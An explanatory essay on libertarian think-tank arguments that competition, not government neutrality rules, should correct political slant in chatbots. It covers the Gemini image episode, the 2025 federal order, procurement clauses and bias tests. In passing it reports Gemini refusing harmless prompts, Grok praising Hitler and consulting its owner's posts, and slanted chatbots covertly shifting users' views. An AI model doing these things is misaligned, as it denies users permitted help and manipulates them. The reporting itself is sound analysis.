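# The Libertarian Case for Market Competition Over Regulation of Chatbot Bias

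## Chatbot bias and the writers who oppose regulating it

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Americans have complained that chatbots take sides in politics, or that AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others, and governments have begun to write rules in response. Writers at the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute, the Mercatus Center and Reason magazine oppose most of those rules, arguing that rival products will correct a biased chatbot better than officials can. Much of their criticism concerns two measures. The July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (the 2025 order) sets conditions on the AI models that federal agencies buy. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 of May 2024 (the Colorado law) targets discrimination when AI systems help decide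 who gets a job, a loan or insurance.

### How political slant enters a chatbot

A chatbot has a political slant if its answers tend to favour one side on contested political questions. This can happen without anyone intending it. Chatbots run on large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A company sets these numbers by having the network repeatedly predict the next word in a huge amount of text from websites, books and news archives. If writers on one side produced more of that text, or if the company's filters keep more of their work, the model will tend to continue a sentence about taxes or abortion as those writers would.

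A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so companies add a stage of human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and engineers then adjust the model's weights so that it produces more of what the raters liked. Raters bring their own opinions to these choices and also follow the company's handbook on harmful answers. Even a preference for cautious, inoffensive replies can have a political effect if the replies are more cautious on some topics than on others.

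Companies also write rules for how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a "constitution". Engineers use such documents in training, sometimes by having a model grade answers against the rules. Bias can enter through the rules themselves or through how the grading model applies them.

Bias can also come from the system prompt, text that the company places ahead of the user's message and that the user normally does not see. Changing it requires no retraining, so how a chatbot handles politics can shift overnight. An outsider who reads a slanted answer usually cannot tell which source of bias produced it, which makes it harder to draft a rule. The 2025 order, for instance, objects to "top-down" bias, but a commentary from the R Street Institute pointed out that the term has no formal definition.

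An open-weight model gives outsiders a good deal of this control. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, write a new system prompt, or train the model further on text and ratings they choose. A church or a trade union could build a chatbot this way without paying for the expensive original training. The download seldom includes the original training text, so the new owner may change the slant of the answers without learning what caused it. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, and users can change only what its app or paid interface allows.

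Elizabeth Nolan Brown wrote in Reason in June 2024 that a marketplace of differing chatbots is the best way to overcome the biases of any one of them. She quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who likened the need for diverse AI assistants to the need for "a free and diverse press". Meta was releasing the weights of its own models at the time, so it had a stake in the comparison.

### Two meanings of "bias"

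A chatbot shows political slant if a student asks whether the state should raise the minimum wage and it gives four paragraphs in favour and one grudging sentence against. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful unequal treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful unequal effect on one, when someone uses an AI system. It can occur when a shop manager screens two hundred job applications with an AI tool that ranks applicants over fifty near the bottom because it learned from the records of past hires, most of them young. Lawyers call the unequal effect a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group under a rule or system, whether or not anyone intended it.

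Dean Ball, one of the writers opposed to the state laws, gave a medical example in February 2025 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Hospital systems used software trained on historical records to recommend care for patients. Because hospitals and insurers had generally spent less on Black patients, the software recommended less care for them. Ball called some of the research on such cases "quite damning" but denied that it justified the new laws. He also described a less clear case, in which a business owner advertises a job on a social media platform and the platform's algorithm shows the advertisement mainly to young people, or mainly to white and Asian men, although the owner never asked for this and may never find out.

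The argument for competition applies much more directly to slant than to discrimination. A student who gets a slanted answer can open a different chatbot, but a job applicant did not choose the screening tool, probably does not know it exists, and cannot switch to another. For discrimination, Ball relies instead on existing civil rights and consumer protection law.

Writers use the phrase "woke AI" for two different problems. Oremus (2025), in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, explained it as a label for chatbots and image generators that people perceive as liberal. The R Street commentary also applied it to state discrimination laws, and called those the more serious problem because a state law binds everyone it covers, while a company's choices about its own model bind nobody else. A single product can raise both problems. Ball, for example, asks in his newsletter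 what would happen if an employer used ChatGPT to filter résumés.

### The Gemini image episode

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini a feature for generating images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of non-white American founders, Vikings and popes. Rinkerman (2025), in *Winning the Race*, also mentions Black Nazis. On 22 February, Google announced that it was pausing the feature (Fortune, 2024). Liz Wolfe suggested in Reason (2024) that Gemini's engineers were trying to guard against a bias towards white or male figures in the training data, and had gone to a hilarious extreme.

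Google's explanation came a day after the pause and was similar to Wolfe's. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, reasoning that a user who asks for football players probably does not want a single ethnicity, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised and promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He did not say whether "tuning" meant changes to the weights, hidden instructions or both. Gemini was again producing pictures of people by August 2025, when Sharon and Brichtova (2025) announced a new editing model in *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*.

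Critics did not accept that this was only a technical slip. Inserra (2024), in the Cato paper *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, attributed the images to a choice by Google "to favor ideology over accuracy", and cited reporting that the company knew its product was overcorrecting. City Journal, a conservative magazine, blamed Google's metrics, which rewarded departures from stereotype and apparently took no account of historical accuracy. All sides agree that the pictures resulted from a deliberate correction, but they disagree about whether Google meant it to apply to historical scenes. The speed of the withdrawal suggests that Google did not. Inserra's broader complaint, about whose values go into such corrections, does not depend on Google's intent.

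Google had been trying to remove the racist and sexist output that, as Fortune noted, AI systems had regularly produced, but its critics accused it of a different kind of bias. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, soon asked Google's parent company for related documents, a request that Brown cited in Reason as an example of the heavy-handed government she feared. Seventeen months later, the White House cited in its 2025 order a model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements in images but did so for other races.

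### The organisations and the writers

Cato and R Street are think tanks in Washington. Cato is libertarian, and R Street, the younger of the two, favours free markets and limited government. Mercatus is a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, and Reason is a libertarian magazine published by the Reason Foundation. People move among the four often enough that agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

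Adam Thierer has worked at three of them. He was director of telecommunications studies at Cato until he left for the Progress & Freedom Foundation in 2005, according to Cato Unbound. He worked at the Mercatus Center from 2010 to 2022 and has been a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute since then. His colleague Spence Purnell, also a resident senior fellow there, studies misinformation and was previously director of technology policy at the Reason Foundation.

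Jennifer Huddleston, a lawyer by training, is a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute and a former research fellow at the Mercatus Center. David Inserra, Cato's fellow for free expression and technology, joined after four years on Meta's content policy teams. He criticises corporate speech codes, having helped write and enforce Meta's rules on hate speech. Matt Mittelsteadt, who had earlier worked at Mercatus, was a research fellow at Cato in July 2025, when he issued its response to the White House's AI plan. Cato now lists him as a former fellow, and he is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Staff journalists, including Brown and Wolfe, wrote Reason's contribution.

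Ball has criticised AI regulation from outside government and made AI policy inside it. He was a research fellow at Mercatus until April 2025, when, as MeriTalk reported, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hired him as a senior adviser. In the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that he personally "held the pen" for most of the drafting of the plan, the administration's AI policy blueprint. He added that his office ran the federal agency review of the three executive orders that went with it, one of which was the 2025 order. He told Thompson (2026), in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*, that his part was largely to shepherd documents through approval, alongside many other people. His role in the review doesn't show that he wrote the 2025 order or agreed with it, but he comments on it as someone who took part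 in the process.

He left in August 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a policy team, according to his own announcement, reported in Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*, so he wrote his later work while employed by a company that sells chatbots. The writers in this group also do not always agree. On the day the plan appeared, Mittelsteadt praised parts of it in a statement for the Cato Institute but called the use of federal purchasing to shape models' ideology its "biggest error".

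### Permissionless innovation and soft law

Thierer set out the principle behind much of this writing in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book that Mercatus published in 2014. He argued that the law should allow new technology by default and restrict it only on evidence of harm. A precautionary rule instead requires developers to meet certain requirements before anyone has shown that their product hurts people. Inserra says most uses of AI should count as "innocent until proven guilty", especially those that involve speech, though he makes an exception for autonomous weapons.

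Under this principle, a company would release a chatbot without a licence or an advance audit, and the state would act afterwards if harm appeared. In the meantime, somebody would bear that harm. Inserra accepts this, writing that society needs time to learn how people abuse a new tool, as it learned to ignore emails from Nigerian princes, and that some swindlers will always succeed. The approach also depends on harm eventually being discovered, which is less likely for a rejected job applicant, who never sees how the software ranked the others, than for a user who can read a slanted answer on the screen.

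Instead of advance regulation, Inserra recommends a set of "soft law" tools, crediting a 2023 study by Thierer. The term ordinarily means standards without legal force, but Inserra's list is broader and begins with enforcing existing law. Police can still prosecute a fraudster who uses AI, and agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Trade Commission already claim authority over AI products. He also recommends voluntary best practices or codes of conduct that companies and outside groups would agree on, product certification by independent bodies, public education about what AI products get wrong, and competition.

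These tools do not work equally well against both kinds of bias. Age discrimination law already applies to employers whose software screens out older applicants. No comparable statute forbids a chatbot from favouring a political party, and Inserra notes that explicitly regulating viewpoints could raise constitutional problems. That leaves voluntary standards, certification, education and competition to counter political slant.

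Inserra argues that AI companies borrowed restrictive norms from social media moderation, and that Google's research on Gemini cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, as authorities. If he is right, soft law (voluntary standards) helped produce the slant he objects to. He replies that soft law is flexible, so competitors can challenge a bad norm, whereas a statute would fix it in place. He also wants the federal government to displace state and local AI laws (preemption), so his programme still calls for some forceful action from Washington.

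### Government actions in the dispute

According to the law firm Covington (2025), federal policy changed direction within three days of President Trump's return to office. By the end of that year, he had issued an order concerning the states. Hendrix (2025) examines that order in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*.

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
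- May 2024: Colorado enacts Senate Bill 24-205 on algorithmic discrimination.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to AI development.
- May to July 2025: The House passes a ten-year pause on state AI regulation, and the Senate strikes it out.
- July 2025: Missouri's attorney general opens an inquiry into chatbots' answers about Trump, as The New York Times' *The chat-bot culture wars are here* reports.
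- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs the 2025 order.
- 11 December 2025: The White House budget office tells agencies how to apply the 2025 order in contracts.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order intended to limit state regulation of AI.
- May 2026: Colorado repeals its 2024 law and replaces it with Senate Bill 26-189.

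## The argument that competition corrects political slant

Inserra published the fullest version of the market argument in July 2024, five months after Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. His Cato paper begins with the right of a company to build its own views into a product and of its customers to leave. He dislikes many of the views that companies build in. He quotes a study by the Future of Free Speech, a research group, which accused chatbot makers of choosing a "sanitized" product from the outset, even though a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who asked for it. But he wants customers to overrule such choices and thinks they are well placed to do so.

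Inserra's reason is that chatbots lack network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Someone who quits Facebook loses touch with everyone who stays, so people put up with rules they resent. Chatbot users have no such connections to lose, and Inserra describes the alternative as "mere clicks away". He therefore argues that restrictive norms will last less long in AI than on social media, and that each new restriction by the leading companies enlarges the market for a rival with different values. He thinks that all users could soon have a personalised AI that fits their own values.

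He argues that regulation stops this process by keeping new companies out. Large companies can afford licences and audits, and he says that many have agreed to rules they expect smaller competitors to struggle with. If newcomers stay out, the existing companies' norms survive. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a past co-author of Thierer's, made much the same argument to a House subcommittee. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) relied on the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory that established firms use political influence to obtain rules that keep competitors out. There is little evidence that regulation has this effect on chatbots. Inserra points out that only 3 of the world's 50 largest technology companies are based in the European Union, but Europe differs from America in many ways besides its regulations.

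Reason and R Street have published parts of the same argument. In *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, Brown (2025) wrote that people who dislike a company's politics can complain, boycott it or switch to a competitor, as conservatives once left Twitter for Gab and liberals later left it for Bluesky. Her examples come from social media, where leaving should be harder than it is with chatbots. In R Street's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, Thierer and Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, concede that many models "reflect elite biases" and ask for conditions in which rival models can compete and criticise one another. Mercatus appears to have published no equivalent argument about chatbots, but it contributed Thierer's general principle of permissionless innovation, which he set out eight years before ChatGPT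 existed.

### Whether users can leave

ChatGPT's lead did not prevent a competitor from growing by more than half in a year. PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. These figures do not yield market shares, since one counts weekly users and the other monthly users, and the same person may appear in both. They also do not show that anybody left ChatGPT, let alone over politics.

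Google is also an unusual competitor because it can put Gemini in front of people who already use its phones and search engine. Companies that can't do this start at a large disadvantage. *Why China Will Win the AI Wars* cited figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in mid-2025 that showed 910 million downloads for ChatGPT and 125 million for DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that had startled the industry that January.

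A product can keep its users without any network effect if its switching costs are high. These are the time, money, data or habits a user loses by moving to a rival. Opening a second chatbot account takes a minute or two, but chatbots can now remember earlier conversations. Someone who has spent a year telling one about her job, health and children's school has to explain it all again to a new one or find a way to transfer it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that personalisation was the answer to disagreements about neutrality. He may be right, but a chatbot that has adapted to its user is also harder to leave.

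Some users do not choose their chatbot. An employer may choose one for its staff, and an assistant built into a phone or an office program comes with the product, whether or not the owner has compared it with others. Other people read chatbot text without having an account they could cancel. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarisation, pointed out to the Washington Post that people who never discuss politics with a chatbot still read text that one has written.

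Users must also notice the slant before they can object to it. In *How to Prevent Woke AI*, a 2025 series of posts, Chilson agrees that chatbots lack strong network effects. He adds that their restrictions are easier to see than those of social media, because a refusal is visible and anyone can repeat a question to probe the limits. He worries more about companies that steer answers covertly. An experiment presented at a Hoover Institution conference in March 2025 suggests that this worry is justified. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and her colleagues had 300 people talk with chatbots without telling them which had a slant, and the slanted ones changed some participants' minds. People who knew more about how language models work were less likely to change their views.

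In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) offered a remedy that needs no regulator. Researchers and journalists publish tests of political bias, much as reviewers do for video games, and users can consult them before choosing a chatbot. This assumes that users will read the tests. The New Republic, in a critical article of July 2026, described a Californian Democrat who gave Claude a ballot listing 61 candidates for governor and finished the whole ballot in half an hour. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time is unlikely to study its test results first. Most people also choose a chatbot for other reasons, such as price or skill at writing code, and may put up with its politics.

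### What the tests find

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford ran the largest study of how users see slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

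The method records what readers perceive, which is what matters for predicting customer dissatisfaction, but it does not show that an answer is wrong. Hall accepts this and notes that an accurate answer can strike people as biased.

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two quizzes designed for people, the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked each question three times in fresh conversations and entered the most common answer, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered leaned left, as they had in earlier tests. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier round, but Pew's quiz still placed it on the left, as an "establishment liberal". The quizzes force chatbots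 to make choices that few users would demand, and the researchers call them an imperfect proxy.

Anthropic's automated method gives a model matching requests from opposing sides and has a second model judge whether the first handles both equally well. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) published the scores, and two of Anthropic's models scored slightly below those of Google and xAI.

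The most recent test, the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), used questions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study but limited each answer to 30 words. It recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. A limit that short may leave no room for the second side of an argument. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives further figures.

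| Product | Harrison: user ratings, 2025 | Brookings: quizzes, 2025 | Axios: even-handedness, 2025 | Schaul: short answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Strongest left slant | Left | 89% | 80% left only |
| Gemini (Google) | Close to neutral | Refused to answer | 97% | Over 90% both sides |
| Claude (Anthropic) | – | Newer version often refused | 95% | 43% left only, 57% both sides |
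| Grok (xAI) | Second-strongest left slant | Further right than before on one quiz, left on the other | 96% | Left only more often than right only |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | – | Left | 66% | – |
| Arya (Gab) | – | Far right | – | Left 12 times as often as right |

Gemini differs from ChatGPT, so a user who wants both sides of an argument can get them by switching. Someone who wants a conservative chatbot has fewer choices. The results for Grok and Arya also depend heavily on the test, which is a problem for the proposal that customers should rely on published scores. Grok can score 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's measure and still seem left-wing to human raters, because a model may help equally with essays for and against the death penalty but oppose it when asked directly.

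Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model, Arya, on "conservative principles". In the quizzes, Arya landed at the far right of Pew's scale, but it answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently and sometimes scrambled the words of the options. Its leftward result in the Post's test may have occurred because the newspaper used the models' developer interfaces and supplied its own system prompt. If some of Arya's conservatism comes from Gab's instructions, the test may have bypassed it.

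### Grok and Llama 4 as market responses

Elon Musk's company xAI sells Grok as the alternative to "woke" AI, which makes it the clearest example of the rival Inserra expects. But Musk has had trouble making Grok that alternative. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times analysis of how successive versions answered the same questions. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. When Hall and his colleagues repeated their survey that summer, raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained it on much the same data as its competitors, or even on their output. If so, a new competitor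 whose owner has different politics won't necessarily offer a different product.

The quickest adjustments came through the system prompt. Fortune reported in July 2025 that Grok had new instructions to assume that some media information was biased, and that it had since told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Within days it was praising Hitler. The New Republic adds that the next version, Grok 4, searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering some contentious questions. A customer who left ChatGPT to avoid OpenAI's opinions could therefore get answers shaped by Musk's.

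Meta, an established company, also announced a shift when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It said that leading models had historically leaned left because of their training data, and that the new model's political lean was comparable to Grok's. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke*, Meta's stated goal was a model that could "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Llama 4 later scored lowest when Anthropic tested models from five companies, which gives little support to Meta's claim, although Anthropic competes with Meta and wrote the test. Meta's motive is disputed. A market writer would see a response to demand, while The New Republic sees surrender to a Republican pressure campaign, which later also used federal purchasing rules. Both accounts are consistent with the timing of the announcement, three months after a change of president.

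### Why variety need not produce accuracy

Suppose that rivals did come to differ as much as their customers wished. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer examined that situation for newspapers in "The Market for News" (2005). They assumed that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that papers can slant stories to please them. Leaving price aside, a reader's dissatisfaction in their model is

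χ(n − d)² + φ(n − b)²

where d is what the evidence supports, b is what the reader believes and n is what the paper prints. The weight χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ how much the reader wants confirmation. The reader is happiest with a report at (χd + φb)/(χ + φ), somewhere between the evidence and the belief.

In a chatbot example, the best estimate is that a higher minimum wage would eliminate 100 jobs in a town. Half the users believe it would eliminate none, half believe it would eliminate 200, and both weights equal 1. A single company that wants to keep all the users does best by answering 100, which leaves each user with a dissatisfaction of 0 + 100² = 10,000. If a second company enters and the two divide the market, one answers 50 and the other 150. Each user's dissatisfaction falls to 50² + 50² = 5,000, but both answers are now wrong by 50 jobs.

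If all the users had believed the cost was zero, both companies would have answered 50, and competition would have lowered prices without improving accuracy. In the full model, price competition makes divided markets even worse. Papers move further apart than even their most partisan readers would like, because readers with no acceptable substitute will pay more. The one benefit is that someone who consults both sources can average 50 and 150 to get the correct figure of 100.

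The argument depends on φ, the strength of users' wish for confirmation. If φ is zero, the accurate answer is also the best commercial one. Some evidence suggests that φ is low for chatbots. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall 2025) reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality than answers slanted towards their own side. Hall and his colleagues also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made many models' answers seem less biased and more trustworthy, so companies can easily meet this demand. This may be the best evidence the market writers have, and it is stronger than anything in Inserra's paper. But rating a single answer in a survey is different from choosing a chatbot for daily use, and people may care less about balance when they make that choice.

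The history of newspapers suggests that competition can encourage either partisanship or neutrality. Hall cites research showing that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a party connection. Cheaper printing and professional journalism then led papers to compete on neutral facts for much of the twentieth century, until cable television and talk radio made partisanship profitable again.

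Even a market that rewards neutrality may reward only the appearance of it. In February 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more. In the Post's test two years later, it was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources. A company that relied only on user ratings could come to treat settled questions as open.

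### A few owners, and open-weight models

Hall is sympathetic to a market of differing chatbots, but fears it could become a media system controlled by billionaires, in which a handful of executives set the political views of products that everybody uses. In testimony, Chilson answered the general charge that the industry is concentrated by pointing out that, by 2024, 11 developers had built models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of the previous year. But he also said that such models have large returns to scale and that companies must keep investing heavily to stay competitive. These costs would keep most newcomers out even without government regulation.

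The R Street essay includes both incumbent firms and regulators among those who should not decide which questions people may ask, yet it still proposes competition as the remedy. Inserra wrote before Hall raised the point. He would probably reply that a government able to define neutrality is a single owner with powers no company executive has, and that rules would further reduce the number of companies. That is a reason not to regulate, but it does not make the market less concentrated.

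Open-weight models are the more direct answer, since outsiders can alter their slant. The Cato Institute writers say little about this. Inserra mentions open source once, in a footnote, and Mittelsteadt's July 2025 statement only welcomes the White House's emphasis on it. Chilson goes further, arguing that if everyone can download a strong model, the model becomes a commodity and companies will compete on how well they adapt it. Jacob Mchangama of the Future of Free Speech told Big Think that with open models no one is "a single choke point".

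David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, has shown that chatbots with different political leanings are technically possible. At the Hoover Institution conference, he presented three models he had built, one leaning left, one leaning right and one designed to give centrist answers. But open models are not necessarily balanced to start with. *Political neutrality in AI can be approximated, if not perfected, researchers say* (Swift, 2025) describes a study in which closed models, including ChatGPT and Claude, avoided politically biased answers better than two open competitors did.

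The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, led the field. Mattox and Krosse, in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry of Truth*, note that Chinese rules require AI to conform to "socialist core values". They cite DeepSeek, which replied, when asked whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, that a yes or no "may not fit the official narrative". DeepSeek's models have also avoided discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre and the detention of Uighurs. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that these models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with.

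Retraining can remove at least some of a model's slant. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original evaded. Perplexity first had experts list about 300 topics that Chinese authorities censor. It reported that the new model answered freely across a test set of more than a thousand examples and reasoned about as well as the original. This kind of retraining works on the listed topics, but a subtler slant on an unlisted topic would pass to every product built on the model.

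## The case against government neutrality rules for chatbots

Advocates of market competition want customers to decide which chatbot slants stay on the market. The federal government is also a customer, and the 2025 order sets a neutrality rule for what the government buys. Agencies may buy only politically neutral models, but companies may still sell other models to the public.

### What the order requires

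The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* begins with a long complaint about "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Besides the Gemini images, it cites an unnamed model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The same passage says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private marketplace. The binding part is calmer in tone and consists mainly of two "Unbiased AI Principles".

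The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The principle of ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. An official who asks for the best case for a carbon tax can therefore get a one-sided essay. A developer can apparently also build in its own judgment if users can easily find out about it. The order requires the White House budget office to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results.

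The ban covers only judgments encoded "intentionally", but a model can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone choosing it. The general demand for a "neutral" tool might cover that case. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

### From the order to the contracts

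The budget office's instructions, memo M-26-04, came three weeks after the order's deadline. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to obtain at least four things from every vendor of a language model:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a "card" summarising the model's training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

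An agency can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of political bias tests if its planned use calls for them. One test the memo suggests uses matched pairs of political prompts, much like the method behind Anthropic's even-handedness scores. Agencies can also ask whether a vendor altered the model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, reads this as covering both state and foreign rules.

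Agencies must make these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) said the memo reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts than like the order's rhetoric. Vought left out the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle.

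Agencies then used the same memo to write quite different rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that bars AI systems from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint in their default behaviour. This is stricter than the order's ban on encoded judgments because it covers results regardless of the developer's intent, and disclosing a slant does not excuse it. Contractors must test for bias, recheck compliance every year and fix any problems at their own expense. If they fail, the department can withhold payment, switch off functions or terminate the contract. The clause does not yet apply to the management contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

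In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, proposed a contract clause that named DEI as an example of a dogma and gave vendors no time to fix a violation. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped the reference to DEI and added written notice and a chance to fix the violation.

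The final version appeared at the end of September and took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the ban on partisan judgments is gone and that contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause also caps a vendor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. But the government may still suspend a model's use at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director said she could not interpret.

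### The defence of the order

Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped the White House define "woke AI", defended the order in City Journal the week Trump signed it. He argues that every AI company builds values into its models, whether it calls them a constitution or safety rules. His example is Anthropic's constitution, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, he says, on critical race theory. In his view, companies can't avoid choosing values, so the only question is which ones. They may choose any they like, and the government may decline to pay for them.

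Market writers who tell dissatisfied users to take their business elsewhere cannot easily deny the government the same freedom. The government also has a reason to choose its chatbot carefully that an ordinary customer lacks, because a person who receives an answer drafted by a benefits office's chatbot cannot switch to another benefits office.

Rufo's premise is a problem for the standard he defends. If every model embodies values, no model is fully neutral, and an official has to decide which values count as neutral. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes a modest neutrality, which means tolerating a wide range of views, from a neutrality free of any ideology (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). He thinks a liberal democracy can reasonably want the modest version in its own tools, but he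 says the other kind does not exist and no engineer can supply it.

Neil Chilson, usually an ally of the market writers, defends the order on narrower grounds. He told the Associated Press that it "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and mainly requires companies to disclose how they deliberately guide a model, which he called "pretty light touch". His view fits his earlier worry about companies covertly steering answers, which disclosure would address. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) also quotes Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, who compared the order to Chinese practice and called it a "softer but still coercive route". Chilson rejected the comparison because China bans particular content and the order does not.

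Chilson is right about the ban on encoded judgments, but the truth-seeking principle has no exception for disclosure. He also spoke ten months before the Department of Energy wrote a clause under which disclosure is no defence, so how burdensome the rule is depends on the agency applying it.

### Purnell and Thierer's objections

In their R Street commentary, Purnell and Thierer accept neutrality as an aspiration but deny that it translates into an enforceable policy. They object first to undefined terms, singling out "top-down ideological bias", a phrase from the administration's AI Action Plan. The order does not use that phrase, but it has the same weakness, since its definitions section covers "agency" and "LLM" but not "woke", "DEI" or "ideological dogmas". They also point out that the plan called for removing "misinformation" and "climate change" from a federal risk framework that contains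 neither term.

Opponents of neutrality rules also warn that definitions will shift as each administration targets the speech it dislikes. A future president could keep the contract terms, replace DEI with climate scepticism as the example of a dogma, and demand changes in the opposite direction. The wording has already changed several times under one president. Most of those changes loosened the rule, which eases the burden on vendors but confirms how much the rule depends on who drafts it.

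The third objection is that neutrality rules would burden developers and contractors. Purnell and Thierer predicted that developers would face a "minefield" of concerns about speech, and contractors later said much the same. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade coalition as saying that its members, who often resell or operate other companies' models, could not generally "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data analytics company that offers other developers' models on its platform, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. Contractors have an interest in lighter terms, and much of their criticism concerned data and open-source software. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, also called the neutrality requirement "unworkable" both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

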